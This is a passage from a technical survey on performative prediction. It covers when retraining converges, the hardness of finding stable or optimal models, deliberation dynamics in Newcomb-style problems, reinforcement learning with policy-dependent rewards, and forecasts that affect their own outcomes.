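With L = 1.5 the performative risk is −x² − x, which falls without limit as x grows in either direction, so there is no optimal model unless x is bounded. If x has to lie between −3 and 3, the best choice is 3, with a loss of −12. Retraining from 0 now gives 1, 2.5 and then 3, where it stays because the next update would exceed the limit. Retraining from −2.5 gives −2.75 and then −3, where it also stays, even though the loss there is −6, which is worse than at 3. The limits therefore add −3 and 3 to the existing stable model at −2, and where retraining ends depends on where it starts.

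An institution that knew the response could use x = −2 straight away and would have no reason to change it. But it would have to either get the number exactly right or stop retraining. If it started at −1.99, each round of retraining would multiply the error by 1.5, and after ten rounds the model would be at about −1.42.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges whenever

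ρ = Lβ/α

is below 1. (The letters are those of Anagnostides and colleagues.) The three quantities are:

- L, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit.
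- α, the strong convexity, is the least rate at which that slope rises as the model changes. It is large when the loss has a sharply curved minimum.

If two models are a distance r apart, their data are at most Lr apart, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βLr. Each slope rises by at least α per unit, so the two minima are at most βLr/α, or ρr, apart. If ρ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together by at least a fixed factor. The function from one round's model to the next is then a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and iteration converges to it from any start. In the worked example α and β are both 1, so ρ is the absolute value of L.

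The closer ρ is to 1, the longer this can take. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes four rounds of retraining if each round multiplies the error by 0.25, but 459 if the factor is 0.99.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that this speed guarantee is the best possible for plain retraining, since in some problems the error shrinks no faster than by the factor ρ. The paper then changes the procedure to use older data as well. The simplest version trains each new model on an equal mixture of the last two sets of data. In the example with L = −1, this produces the models 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.5625, which eventually settle at 1/2.

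Khorsandi and colleagues measure sensitivity differently from Perdomo and colleagues, but the limit for plain retraining is also 1 on their scale. Averaging two sets of data raises it to about 1.155, which they call a modest improvement, and averaging more than two has not given them a better guarantee. Averaging also does not make the models converge in the example with L = 1.5, where they run 0, 1, 1.75, 3.06 and so on, because the old and new data lie on the same side of the solution.

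Past data can also help there. Deploying the model 0 produced z = 1, and deploying the model 1 produced z = 2.5. If the institution knows that the response is a straight line, these two observations determine the line, and solving the fixed-point equation gives −2 without a third deployment.

### Just above the threshold

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1, so there is probably no better algorithm that always works where retraining fails.

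PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for reasons similar to those behind fixed-point theorems. The typical problem gives the start of one path in an enormous network of one-way paths and asks for an end. Following the path works, but it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Finding a Nash equilibrium between two players is also PPAD-complete, and computer scientists don't expect a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

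The required precision determines how far above 1 the difficulty begins. For a tolerance of ε, the proof covers values of ρ up to about 1 + ε/0.0147, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the problem is already hard at ρ = 1.07. Fast methods still work in a narrow zone above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give one for ρ within roughly ε⁴ of 1, and a 2025 method by Diakonikolas covers ρ within roughly ε of 1, though its running time grows faster as the tolerance shrinks.

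The result holds even for a quadratic loss and an affine response (a constant plus a linear term), as in the worked example. The example took one line of algebra, but the problem is harder when there are many parameters with limits on their values. Without limits, a model with d parameters leads to d linear equations, which a computer solves quickly. But if each parameter has to lie between 0 and 1, then at a stable model each one may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. With 20 parameters there are 3²⁰ such combinations, about 3.5 billion, and no known method avoids a search of this kind in every case.

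Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't rest on any unproved assumption about computation. For some problems with ρ just above 1, any method that can learn about the response only by putting in a model and seeing what retraining returns needs a number of such steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result concerns responses more complicated than affine ones. An affine response can be worked out completely from d + 1 well-chosen deployments, so the difficulty is all in the calculation that follows.

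These are worst-case results. A particular lender may face a response with ρ well above 1 and still find a stable model easily.

### Alternating between models

Some responses have no stable model. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so the outcome jumps at the cut-off and no finite L describes the response. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a simple case with such a jump. The model x is a number from 0 to 1, and the loss is (z − x)². The outcome z is 1 if x is at most one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no model is stable. The optimal model is x = 1/2, with a loss of 0.25.

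Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the institution draw its model at random from a mixture. They count a mixture as stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. In the example, using 0.5 half the time and 0.51 the other half gives an average loss of 0.255. Half the outcomes are then ones and half are zeros, and the best single model for them, 0.5, would have had an average loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.005.

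This is weaker than requiring a single model to be stable. Whenever the institution draws the model 0.5, the outcome is 1, which the model 1 would have fitted perfectly.

Farina and Perdomo use no-regret algorithms to find a stable mixture. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. The algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Apart from random error in the data, this average equals the amount by which an equal mixture of all the models used so far falls short of stability. So any no-regret algorithm yields an approximately stable mixture, whatever the response.

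One such algorithm for this loss trains on all past data instead of only the latest. In the example, its models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57, which approach one half from above. Many organisations keep their old records when they retrain, and Farina and Perdomo suggest that this is one reason runaway feedback is less common than the theory of plain retraining implies.

The method requires the loss to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 − (z − x)², so the institution wants its model to be far from the data, and that the data always land exactly on the model. The loss is then always 1. Whatever mixture the institution uses, either the model 0 or the model 1 would have lost at most 0.75 on the same data. The institution faces the same problem as the man in Damascus when Death can foresee his coin toss.

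The number of deployments can also be limited. A social media platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a convex loss, the no-regret approach needs on the order of 1/ε² deployments to reach a tolerance of ε, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this to about d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and the same tolerance, that is 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

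Farina and Perdomo's procedure measures the slope of the loss on the data that each deployed model produces. The slope rules out roughly half of the remaining alternatives, those that would not have done better on these data. When almost none are left, the procedure calculates how often to use each deployed model. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when high precision is required.

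If ρ is at most 1, the institution can replace the mixture with the average of the models in it, because that average is a stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining may alternate forever.

### Maximising can be hard too

An institution that wants the optimal model doesn't have to solve a fixed-point equation, but finding that model can be even harder. In the table, "easy" means some known algorithm's running time grows only moderately with problem size.

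| Problem | Self-consistent choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss x²/2 − xz with many parameters, limits and an affine response; ρ up to 1/2 | Easy | Easy |
| The same, ρ between 1/2 and 1 | Easy | NP-hard |
| The same, ρ just above 1 | PPAD-complete | NP-hard |
| Strategic classification | Unknown | NP-hard |
| One agent with imperfect recall | CLS-complete | NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, and they consider NP-hardness stronger evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness.

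The first three rows follow from the shape of the performative risk. In the one-parameter example, the risk was (1/2 − L)x² − x, which is convex only if L is at most 1/2. With many parameters and a larger L, the risk can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Any quadratic function of this kind, up to scale, is the risk for some response with ρ below 1. Minimising such functions within limits on the parameters is a standard NP-hard problem. So in some cases retraining finds the stable model quickly, but finding the optimal model is impractical.

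In strategic classification, a jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and people can then change their features, at a cost, to be accepted. The jury wants its decisions to be right after people have adapted. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding the jury's best rule is NP-hard.

A common response to such results is to settle for a local optimum, here a rule that the jury can't improve by changing its decision about any single type of applicant. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding such a rule is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PLS. These are problems solvable by making small improvements until none is left, a search that always ends but may take exponentially many steps. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a stable rule in this setting, but the problem is PPAD-hard if the jury can also influence what it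 costs people to change, for instance through audits and penalties.

The last row covers agents that, like the forgetful driver, can't tell some of their decision points apart. Their average payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities they choose, because the probability of each route is a product of the probabilities along it. Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into a problem of this type. Maximizing a polynomial is NP-hard in general, so finding the best probabilities for these agents is too, even when all the decision points look alike and the agent passes at most three.

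A self-consistent plan only has to pass the test that the driver applies on the road, which checks small changes. Finding such a plan is CLS-complete, at least when one can calculate how rarely the agent might reach a decision point. CLS consists of the problems in both PPAD and PLS, so either a fixed-point argument or a search by small improvements shows that they have a solution. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that the difficulty depends on the precision required. A fast algorithm can find such a plan if a moderate error is acceptable, but finding the best plan remains NP-hard.

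These results apply to an agent that treats its choice as a single act. If it treats the choice as a policy for every decision point that looks the same, finding a self-consistent plan is PLS-complete. The preferred personal equilibrium requires the best self-consistent plan, and finding that doesn't avoid the difficulty of maximising. Tewolde and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any self-consistent plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard.

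### Searching for the optimal model directly

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, argue that institutions should aim for the optimal model because a stable one can be very bad. In their main example, the data follow z = Lx, without the constant. With L = 0.75 and x between −3 and 3, the performative risk is −0.25x². This is highest at 0, so the only stable model within the limits is also the worst. Starting from 3, retraining gives 2.25, 1.69 and so on, converging to 0 in line with the theory, while the loss rises in every round from −2.25 towards 0.

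Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if ρ is at most one half and the response meets a further condition, which affine responses satisfy. For some losses and responses, the risk is convex at any ρ. When it is convex, every local minimum is also global, so an institution can find the optimum by moving downhill. But the institution can't calculate which way is downhill without knowing how the data respond.

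Derivative-free methods don't need that knowledge. The institution deploys slightly altered versions of its model, measures how well each one does, and moves in the direction that seems better. This requires very little information about the response but a great many data points, on the order of d²/Δ² for d parameters and an error of Δ.

Alternatively, the institution can first estimate how the data respond to its model. In Miller and colleagues' method, it deploys randomly chosen models, fits a linear response to the resulting data, and then minimises the estimated performative risk on a computer. If the response is linear, this needs only about d/Δ data points, or roughly 10,000 instead of 100 million for 100 parameters and an error of 0.01. In the worked example with L = 0.25, the models 0 and 1 produce the data 1 and 1.25, from which the institution can infer that z = 1 + 0.25x and calculate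 the optimum, x = 2.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation of loan applicants who change their features to look more creditworthy. The two-stage method needed a few thousand data points, while the derivative-free method had not finished after a million. The two-stage method also gave more accurate decisions than two versions of retraining by small steps. But the simulated applicants responded linearly, as the institution assumed, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when the institution assumes the wrong form of response.

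Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much the institution knows about the response. If it can simulate the response in detail, it can test any number of models without deploying them. Otherwise, it has to explore, and in principle the best model could be anywhere. According to Farina and Perdomo's paper on deployments, every known method for finding the optimal model relies on substantial assumptions about the response, while their own method for finding stable mixtures requires none.

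### Deliberation as iteration

A person thinking through a decision can get into the same kind of loop as an institution that retrains its model. The man in Damascus always prefers the city he has not settled on, so he keeps switching between the two cities, just as the retrained models alternate between 0 and 1.

Skyrms described a more gradual process in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent assigns a probability to each of its possible acts. It calculates their expected payoffs, makes the better acts somewhat more probable, revises its beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. Skyrms requires the adjustment rule to "seek the good", meaning that it raises an act's probability only if the act's expected payoff is higher than the status quo, which is the average of all the acts' expected payoffs weighted by their current probabilities. The process stops when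 no act has a higher expected payoff than the status quo.

According to Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, an agent would be incoherent if it simply took the act that looked best at the start while thinking that further deliberation might lead it to a different decision.

Schwarz's online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics*, uses one such rule. Let c(A) be the amount by which act A is better than the status quo, or 0 if it isn't better. The new probability of A is

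(k × P(A) + c(A)) / (k + the sum of c over all acts),

where P(A) is the old probability and a larger k means smaller steps. Suppose the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability 0.2 and expects Death there with the same probability. With payoffs of 10 for survival and 0 for death, Aleppo is worth 8, Damascus 2 and the status quo 3.2, so c is 4.8 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus. With k = 10, the probability of Aleppo rises to 46%, then 48% and 49%, and approaches one half. With k = 1, it jumps to 86%, falls to 12%, rises to 89%, and ends up alternating between about 11% and 89%.

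The fixed point is the same in both cases, and only step size determines whether deliberation reaches it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that continuous deliberation always converges in Death in Damascus, and that deliberation in separate steps converges if the steps become small enough over time. Convergence is not a problem in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing looks better throughout deliberation.

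When there are several fixed points, the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. In the Nice Demon problem, the first act has a payoff of 1 and the second a payoff of 2 if the demon predicted the act correctly, and 0 otherwise. If the agent assigns probability p both to taking the first act and to the demon having predicted it, the acts have expected payoffs of p and 2(1 − p), which are equal at p = 2/3. An agent that starts above 2/3 becomes increasingly confident that it will take the first act, and one that starts below becomes increasingly confident that it will take the second. An agent that starts at 90%, for example, settles on the first act, even though its payoff is half that of the second.

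Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) used Skyrms's process to defend causal decision theory against Egan's counterexamples. Armendt defends the theory similarly in Egan's own version of the shooting case, in which a woman who is confident of her aim considers shooting a rival. He argues that Egan takes the advice the theory gives for the woman's initial beliefs and applies it after her inclination to shoot has given her evidence of the brain lesion. If she deliberates until her beliefs stop changing, shooting and refraining look equally good.

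That leaves open what the agent should then do. On Arntzenius's account, deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, a state of divided confidence between the acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on calculating expected payoffs incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version. Armendt holds that an agent with divided confidence faces a tie and may pick either act. A tie will not satisfy those who share Egan's view that shooting is plainly irrational.

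An agent that knows the payoffs could solve the equation directly instead of deliberating step by step. In the Nice Demon problem, however, the equation has three solutions, p = 0, p = 2/3 and p = 1, whereas deliberation from given beliefs leads to one. The path of deliberation can also matter in itself. In Schwarz's variant with Death's sister, who punishes indecision, deliberation moves the man towards equal confidence in both cities, which gets him killed.

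## Learning from rewards that depend on the policy

An agent that doesn't know its payoff function can try actions and observe the rewards. Reinforcement learning studies such agents, usually assuming that rewards depend only on the agent's situation and action. Under that assumption, a well-designed learner ends up with the best policy. If rewards also depend on the policy, many standard learners can converge only to a self-consistent policy, and some never converge.

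### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the state and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process by adding the agent's policy as an input to both the rewards and the transitions. The rewards and transitions are defined even for actions that the policy never takes, so the process specifies how much an agent that always one-boxes would receive if it two-boxed. When there is only one state, as in Newcomb's problem, the expected reward is the two-place payoff V(a, e), where e is the agent's own policy.

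The cautious self-driving car is a process of this type, because the reward for giving way depends on how often such cars give way. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully timid autonomous cars. They also mention viewers who skip a cat video they would like to watch because cat videos would then fill their recommendations. They expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions rather than its policy.

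One could also model many of these cases as games by assuming that the other players respond in the way that is best for them. A Newcomblike process allows any response, so it suits traffic, where few people reason well about unlikely crashes.

When the predictor forecasts the agent's action rather than its policy, as in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing always gives a reward of 10 and two-boxing always gives 5, so a standard learner soon prefers to one-box. The difficulties below arise when the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which action will be sampled from them.

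### A value for each action

A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action pays. After taking a and receiving the reward r, it updates the estimate to

(1 − k) × Q(a) + k × r,

where k is the learning rate. If k is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, Q(a) is the plain average of its rewards so far. With several states, the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state and includes later rewards.

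The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also has to explore the others. An ε-greedy agent explores with a small probability ε. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost uniformly at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually lower ε or τ over time.

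Suppose such an agent one-boxes in 90% of rounds and the predictor knows this. The opaque box is then full in 90% of rounds, whichever action the agent draws, so the average payoff is 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing. If the agent one-boxes in only 10% of rounds, the averages are 1 and 6. Two-boxing looks better by 5 in both cases because the two averages come from rounds in which the predictor expected the same policy. Choosing the action with the higher average therefore maximises V(a, e) over a, with e fixed by the agent's recent behaviour, and has the same flaw as the car manufacturer's test.

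Bell and colleagues prove what this implies for where learning can end, under two conditions:

- The agent is greedy in the limit, so the probability that it takes an action with a nearly maximal estimate approaches 1.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit, so if its policy converges, the estimates converge to the true expected rewards under that policy.

If such an agent's policy converges, the limit is self-consistent in every state the agent visits infinitely often. Otherwise the agent would keep taking some action even though another was better under the final policy, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy. Bell and colleagues show that several common update rules, including Q-learning, satisfy the second condition if the process is continuous, the learning rates are suitable and the agent never stops exploring. In Newcomb's problem, these learners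 can converge only to two-boxing.

An agent that stops exploring is less constrained. The actions it keeps taking must yield equal rewards, but its estimates for the others may be wrong. It could remain a one-boxer just because it never learned the reward for two-boxing.

Another example shows how much a learner can lose by settling on a self-consistent policy. Let p be the probability of taking the first of two actions. The first action's payoff is 1 − 100(p − ½)², and the second's is 1 less. The best policy is p = 0.505, with an average payoff of about 0.50. But the first action is always better by 1, so the only self-consistent policy is to take it every time, which gives a payoff of −24.

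### Learners that never settle

Kakutani's theorem implies that every continuous Newcomblike process has a self-consistent policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, for example, the only self-consistent policy is to toss a fair coin, whereas an ε-greedy agent always heavily favours one city. Death goes to that city, so the other one looks better and the agent switches. The agent may end up spending half its days in each city, as it would by tossing a coin, but it dies on nearly all of those days instead of half of them.

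Failing to settle on a policy can also help an agent. Suppose an ε-greedy agent in Newcomb's problem values each action by the plain average of its past payoffs and explores less and less often. So far it has one-boxed and received 10 a round. When it eventually tries two-boxing, it gets 15 and switches. The predictor now expects two-boxing, so the following rounds pay 5, and after one or two of them the average for two-boxing is back at 10 or below. The agent then returns to one-boxing until it next explores. Its policy never converges, yet it one-boxes in almost every round. An agent that starts by two-boxing doesn't get this benefit, because it finds an empty box whenever it tries one-boxing.

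Bell and colleagues' theorems about action frequencies permit both outcomes. For one-state problems and agents that are nearly deterministic at any given time, they prove that all actions with a lasting share of the rounds must yield the same reward when the agent is certain to take them. One-boxing with certainty yields 10 and two-boxing with certainty yields 5, so the agent can't divide its rounds between them in fixed proportions.

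A softmax agent can settle on a mixture if its temperature falls slowly. Bell and colleagues tested this in the asymmetric Death in Damascus, where going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both self-consistent and optimal. They set the temperature at step n to n^(−c), so a larger c means faster cooling. They counted a run as successful if the agent's estimated value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. The true value is 6.67 under the optimal policy and 5 for an agent that always goes to Aleppo. They ran 20,000 simulations for most values of c and 510,000 for each of several values between 0.5 and 0.55.

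The agents succeeded reliably when cooling was slow enough, and the curve of success rates had a kink at c = 0.5. Sampling error plausibly explains this. At c = 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 steps is about 0.08, and the agent chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3 if its estimate for Aleppo is 0.05 higher than its estimate for Damascus. Random errors in an average over n trials shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the temperature falls at the same rate when c = 0.5. If the temperature falls faster than that, small errors in the estimates cause large swings in behaviour.

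Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly doesn't always make its policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and only one self-consistent policy, taking each action a third of the time. Near that policy, each action earns a bonus proportional to its own probability. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the actions pay about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The agent then learns to take the first action more often and moves away from the even mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the agent explores forever, uses the same learning rate for all actions and becomes ever more sensitive to differences in its estimates, as a softmax agent does when its temperature falls to zero.

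Their last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that mostly plays rock finds that paper does better, so it shifts to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the agent went through long phases of mostly playing one action, each longer than the last. One would expect this if the estimates are averages over the whole past, since a longer record takes more new rounds to change.

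| Problem | Payoff of the self-consistent policy | Best payoff | What learners do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 5 | 10 | Can settle only on two-boxing | Proved |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | 6.67 | 6.67 | Softmax agents settle if they cool slowly | Simulations |
| Repellor Problem | 2.03 | 2.03 | Softmax agents never settle | Proved |
| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | −3 | 0 | Softmax agents never settle, and the action frequencies of ε-greedy agents never converge | Conjectured, with supporting simulations |

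In the Repellor Problem, the two decision rules recommend the same policy, but the learner can't reach it. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the only self-consistent policy is an even mixture of the three moves, which is the worst policy on the diagonal. An agent that always played rock would draw every round.

### A value for each policy

An agent can instead learn a value for each policy. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could try one-boxing with probability p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, keep each policy long enough for the predictor to adjust, and record the average reward. The averages would approach 5 + 5p, so the agent would choose p = 1. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider.

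A learner that compares whole policies has far more options to evaluate than one that estimates the value of each action. With two actions in each of ten states, a value-based learner needs 20 estimates, one for each action in each state. If a learner instead compares policies whose action probabilities vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11¹⁰ of them, or about 26 billion. Each trial also has to last until other people's expectations have adjusted to the new policy. If drivers need a month to get used to a new driving style, testing eleven styles takes almost a year.

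### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports tests of an agent that compares whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. A hypothesis can leave some facts open without assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst case across those possibilities is best.

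In the Newcomb experiment, the opaque box held 10 or nothing, the second box held 1, and the predictor had accuracy α. The agent calculated the expected reward of each policy on a grid and chose the best. The diagonal payoff changes at the rate 10(2α − 1) − 1 as the probability of one-boxing rises, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above this threshold, two-boxed below it, and earned the optimal reward.

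The experimenters gave the agent the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy rather than having it learn them. This left no uncertainty, so the agent's worst case was the same as its expected case. The experiment therefore confirms that an argmax over the diagonal payoff finds the best policy when the agent knows that payoff, but it doesn't show that the agent could have learned the payoff itself.

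The same work includes a learning experiment without a predictor. The agent chooses between two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally causes a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

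The forum post *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* deals with repeated encounters with a perfect predictor. Its hypothesis includes the predicted policy in the state of the world but doesn't specify which policy that is. Any outcome in which the agent acts against the prediction counts as a logical contradiction and has zero weight. Suppose the loss is 0 for receiving the million and 1 for receiving only the thousand. A one-boxer has a loss of 0 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the other case contributes nothing, so its worst-case loss is 0. A two-boxer has a loss of 1 if the predictor expected two-boxing, so its worst-case loss is 1. The agent chooses the policy with the lower worst-case loss, so it one-boxes.

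Deleting the contradictions removes every outcome in which the prediction differs from the action. The post concludes that a learner with this hypothesis must converge to one-boxing to have low regret. This result describes any learner that achieves low regret but doesn't provide a method for achieving it. It also requires the learner to start with a hypothesis that already rules out wrong predictions.

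The method also handles the termite letter problem from the dispute between evidential and functional decision theory. Let the chance of termites be 1%, and let the loss be 1 for $1,000,000 in damage and 0.001 for paying $1,000. An agent that would pay has a worst-case expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099, and one that would refuse has a worst-case expected loss of 0.01. An agent using the method therefore refuses to pay, as functional decision theory recommends.

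### Following the gradient

Policy-gradient methods, which are widely used in reinforcement learning, avoid listing policies by changing the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected reward. In their ordinary form, they treat the environment as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff V(p, q) has a slope of −5 in p, the probability of one-boxing, when the predictor's expectation q is fixed, so the agent learns to two-box. The effect through q adds +10, so the diagonal payoff V(p, p) has a slope of +5.

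Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, prove that in general the gradient of the diagonal payoff is the ordinary policy gradient plus one term for how rewards shift with the policy and another for how transitions shift with it. They compared an algorithm that uses all three terms with two that look for a stable policy. In a simulated grid world, over 20 runs of 1,000 iterations, their algorithm reached an average return of about 18. Of the other two, one settled almost immediately and stayed near 0, and the other fluctuated without notable improvement.

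The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. For the type of environment that Basu and colleagues analyse in most detail, the proof allows a remaining gap of up to R/(1 − γ), where rewards lie between −R and R and the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. This gap is half the range of total returns, which lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). The algorithm also needs to know or estimate how rewards and transitions respond to the policy, which an agent can't determine from the rewards of a single policy.

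Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that requirement by deploying pairs of slightly different policies and comparing their total rewards. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with probability 0.6 yields 8 and with probability 0.4 yields 7. Dividing the difference in reward, 1, by the difference in probability, 0.2, gives the correct slope of 5. Chen and Huang prove that their method can get as close as desired to the best policy, but the number of policy evaluations grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many evaluations.

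Their proof also requires the bonus for randomness to be large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds, and "best" then refers to the payoff including the bonus. If the bonus in Newcomb's problem is λ times the entropy of the policy (a standard measure of randomness), the best policy one-boxes with odds of exp(5/λ) to 1. It one-boxes 99.3% of the time when λ = 1, but only 73% when λ = 5.

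### Stable policies in changing environments

Most research on this problem, which machine-learning researchers call performative reinforcement learning, has looked for self-consistent policies. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) introduced the performatively stable policy and proved that a form of repeated retraining converges to one under suitable assumptions about the environment. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to several agents whose interests are aligned in a particular way. They found that if each agent follows its ordinary policy gradient, the agents reach a joint policy that is stable in the same sense, up to an error caused by the changing environment.

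These results assume that the environment responds smoothly. When other agents respond, a small policy change can abruptly change their behaviour, and there may be no single stable policy. In prediction problems with a convex loss, Farina and Perdomo solved this problem by drawing models from a mixture. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that mixtures are not enough once actions also determine which states the agent reaches.

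Local stability weights the possible gain from switching to another policy in each state by how often the current policies visit that state, while global stability weights it by how often the alternative policy would. A mixture can therefore be locally stable even though another policy would do much better by reaching states that the current policies rarely visit. Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly the environment responds to the deployed policy, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of deployments. He also constructs an environment, a chain of states leading to either a rewarding end or a worthless one, in which some mixture is exactly locally stable but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

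## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In most of the problems so far, someone forecasts the agent's action. For a pollster or a central bank, the forecast is the action, and the public responds to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this response makes correct economic forecasts impossible, because any forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses an election to illustrate how a forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely. If a pollster announces that a candidate is almost certain to win, her supporters may stay at home. In the model, announcing a probability p moves her true chance of winning a fraction 4(p − 0.5)² of the way towards one half. Suppose her chance would be 80% without a forecast. Announcing 80% lowers it to 69%, and announcing 100% lowers it to 50%. But if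 the pollster announces 73.4%, her chance becomes 73.4%, and the forecast is accurate.

### When a correct forecast exists

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. In the election, the correct private prediction is 80% and the correct public one is 73.4%. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public prediction of a price exists if the price stays within limits and responds continuously to the prediction. Herbert Simon published a similar result for elections in the same year.

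For a single probability, the proof works like the earlier one for two actions. Let R(p) be the chance of the event after the forecaster announces p. Since R(p) lies between 0 and 1, R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If R is continuous, the difference is therefore zero for some p, where R(p) = p. In the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by noting that nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is a special case of Kakutani's and also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

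If an event's chance does not depend continuously on its forecast, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes policymakers who impose social distancing if the announced probability of a Covid-19 wave is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. The true chance of a wave is therefore 0 after any forecast above one half and 1 after any other forecast.

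Votes come in whole numbers, so an election result can't vary continuously with the forecast. But if a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump by more than a few votes, some forecast is correct to within those few votes.

When the jump is large, a forecaster can randomise, like an institution that draws its model from a mixture. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can find randomised forecasts that pass a wide range of accuracy tests, no matter how abruptly the outcome responds to the forecast. In the Covid example, a forecaster who announces 50% half the time and 51% the other half is accurate on average to within half a percentage point, though each announcement is badly wrong on its own.

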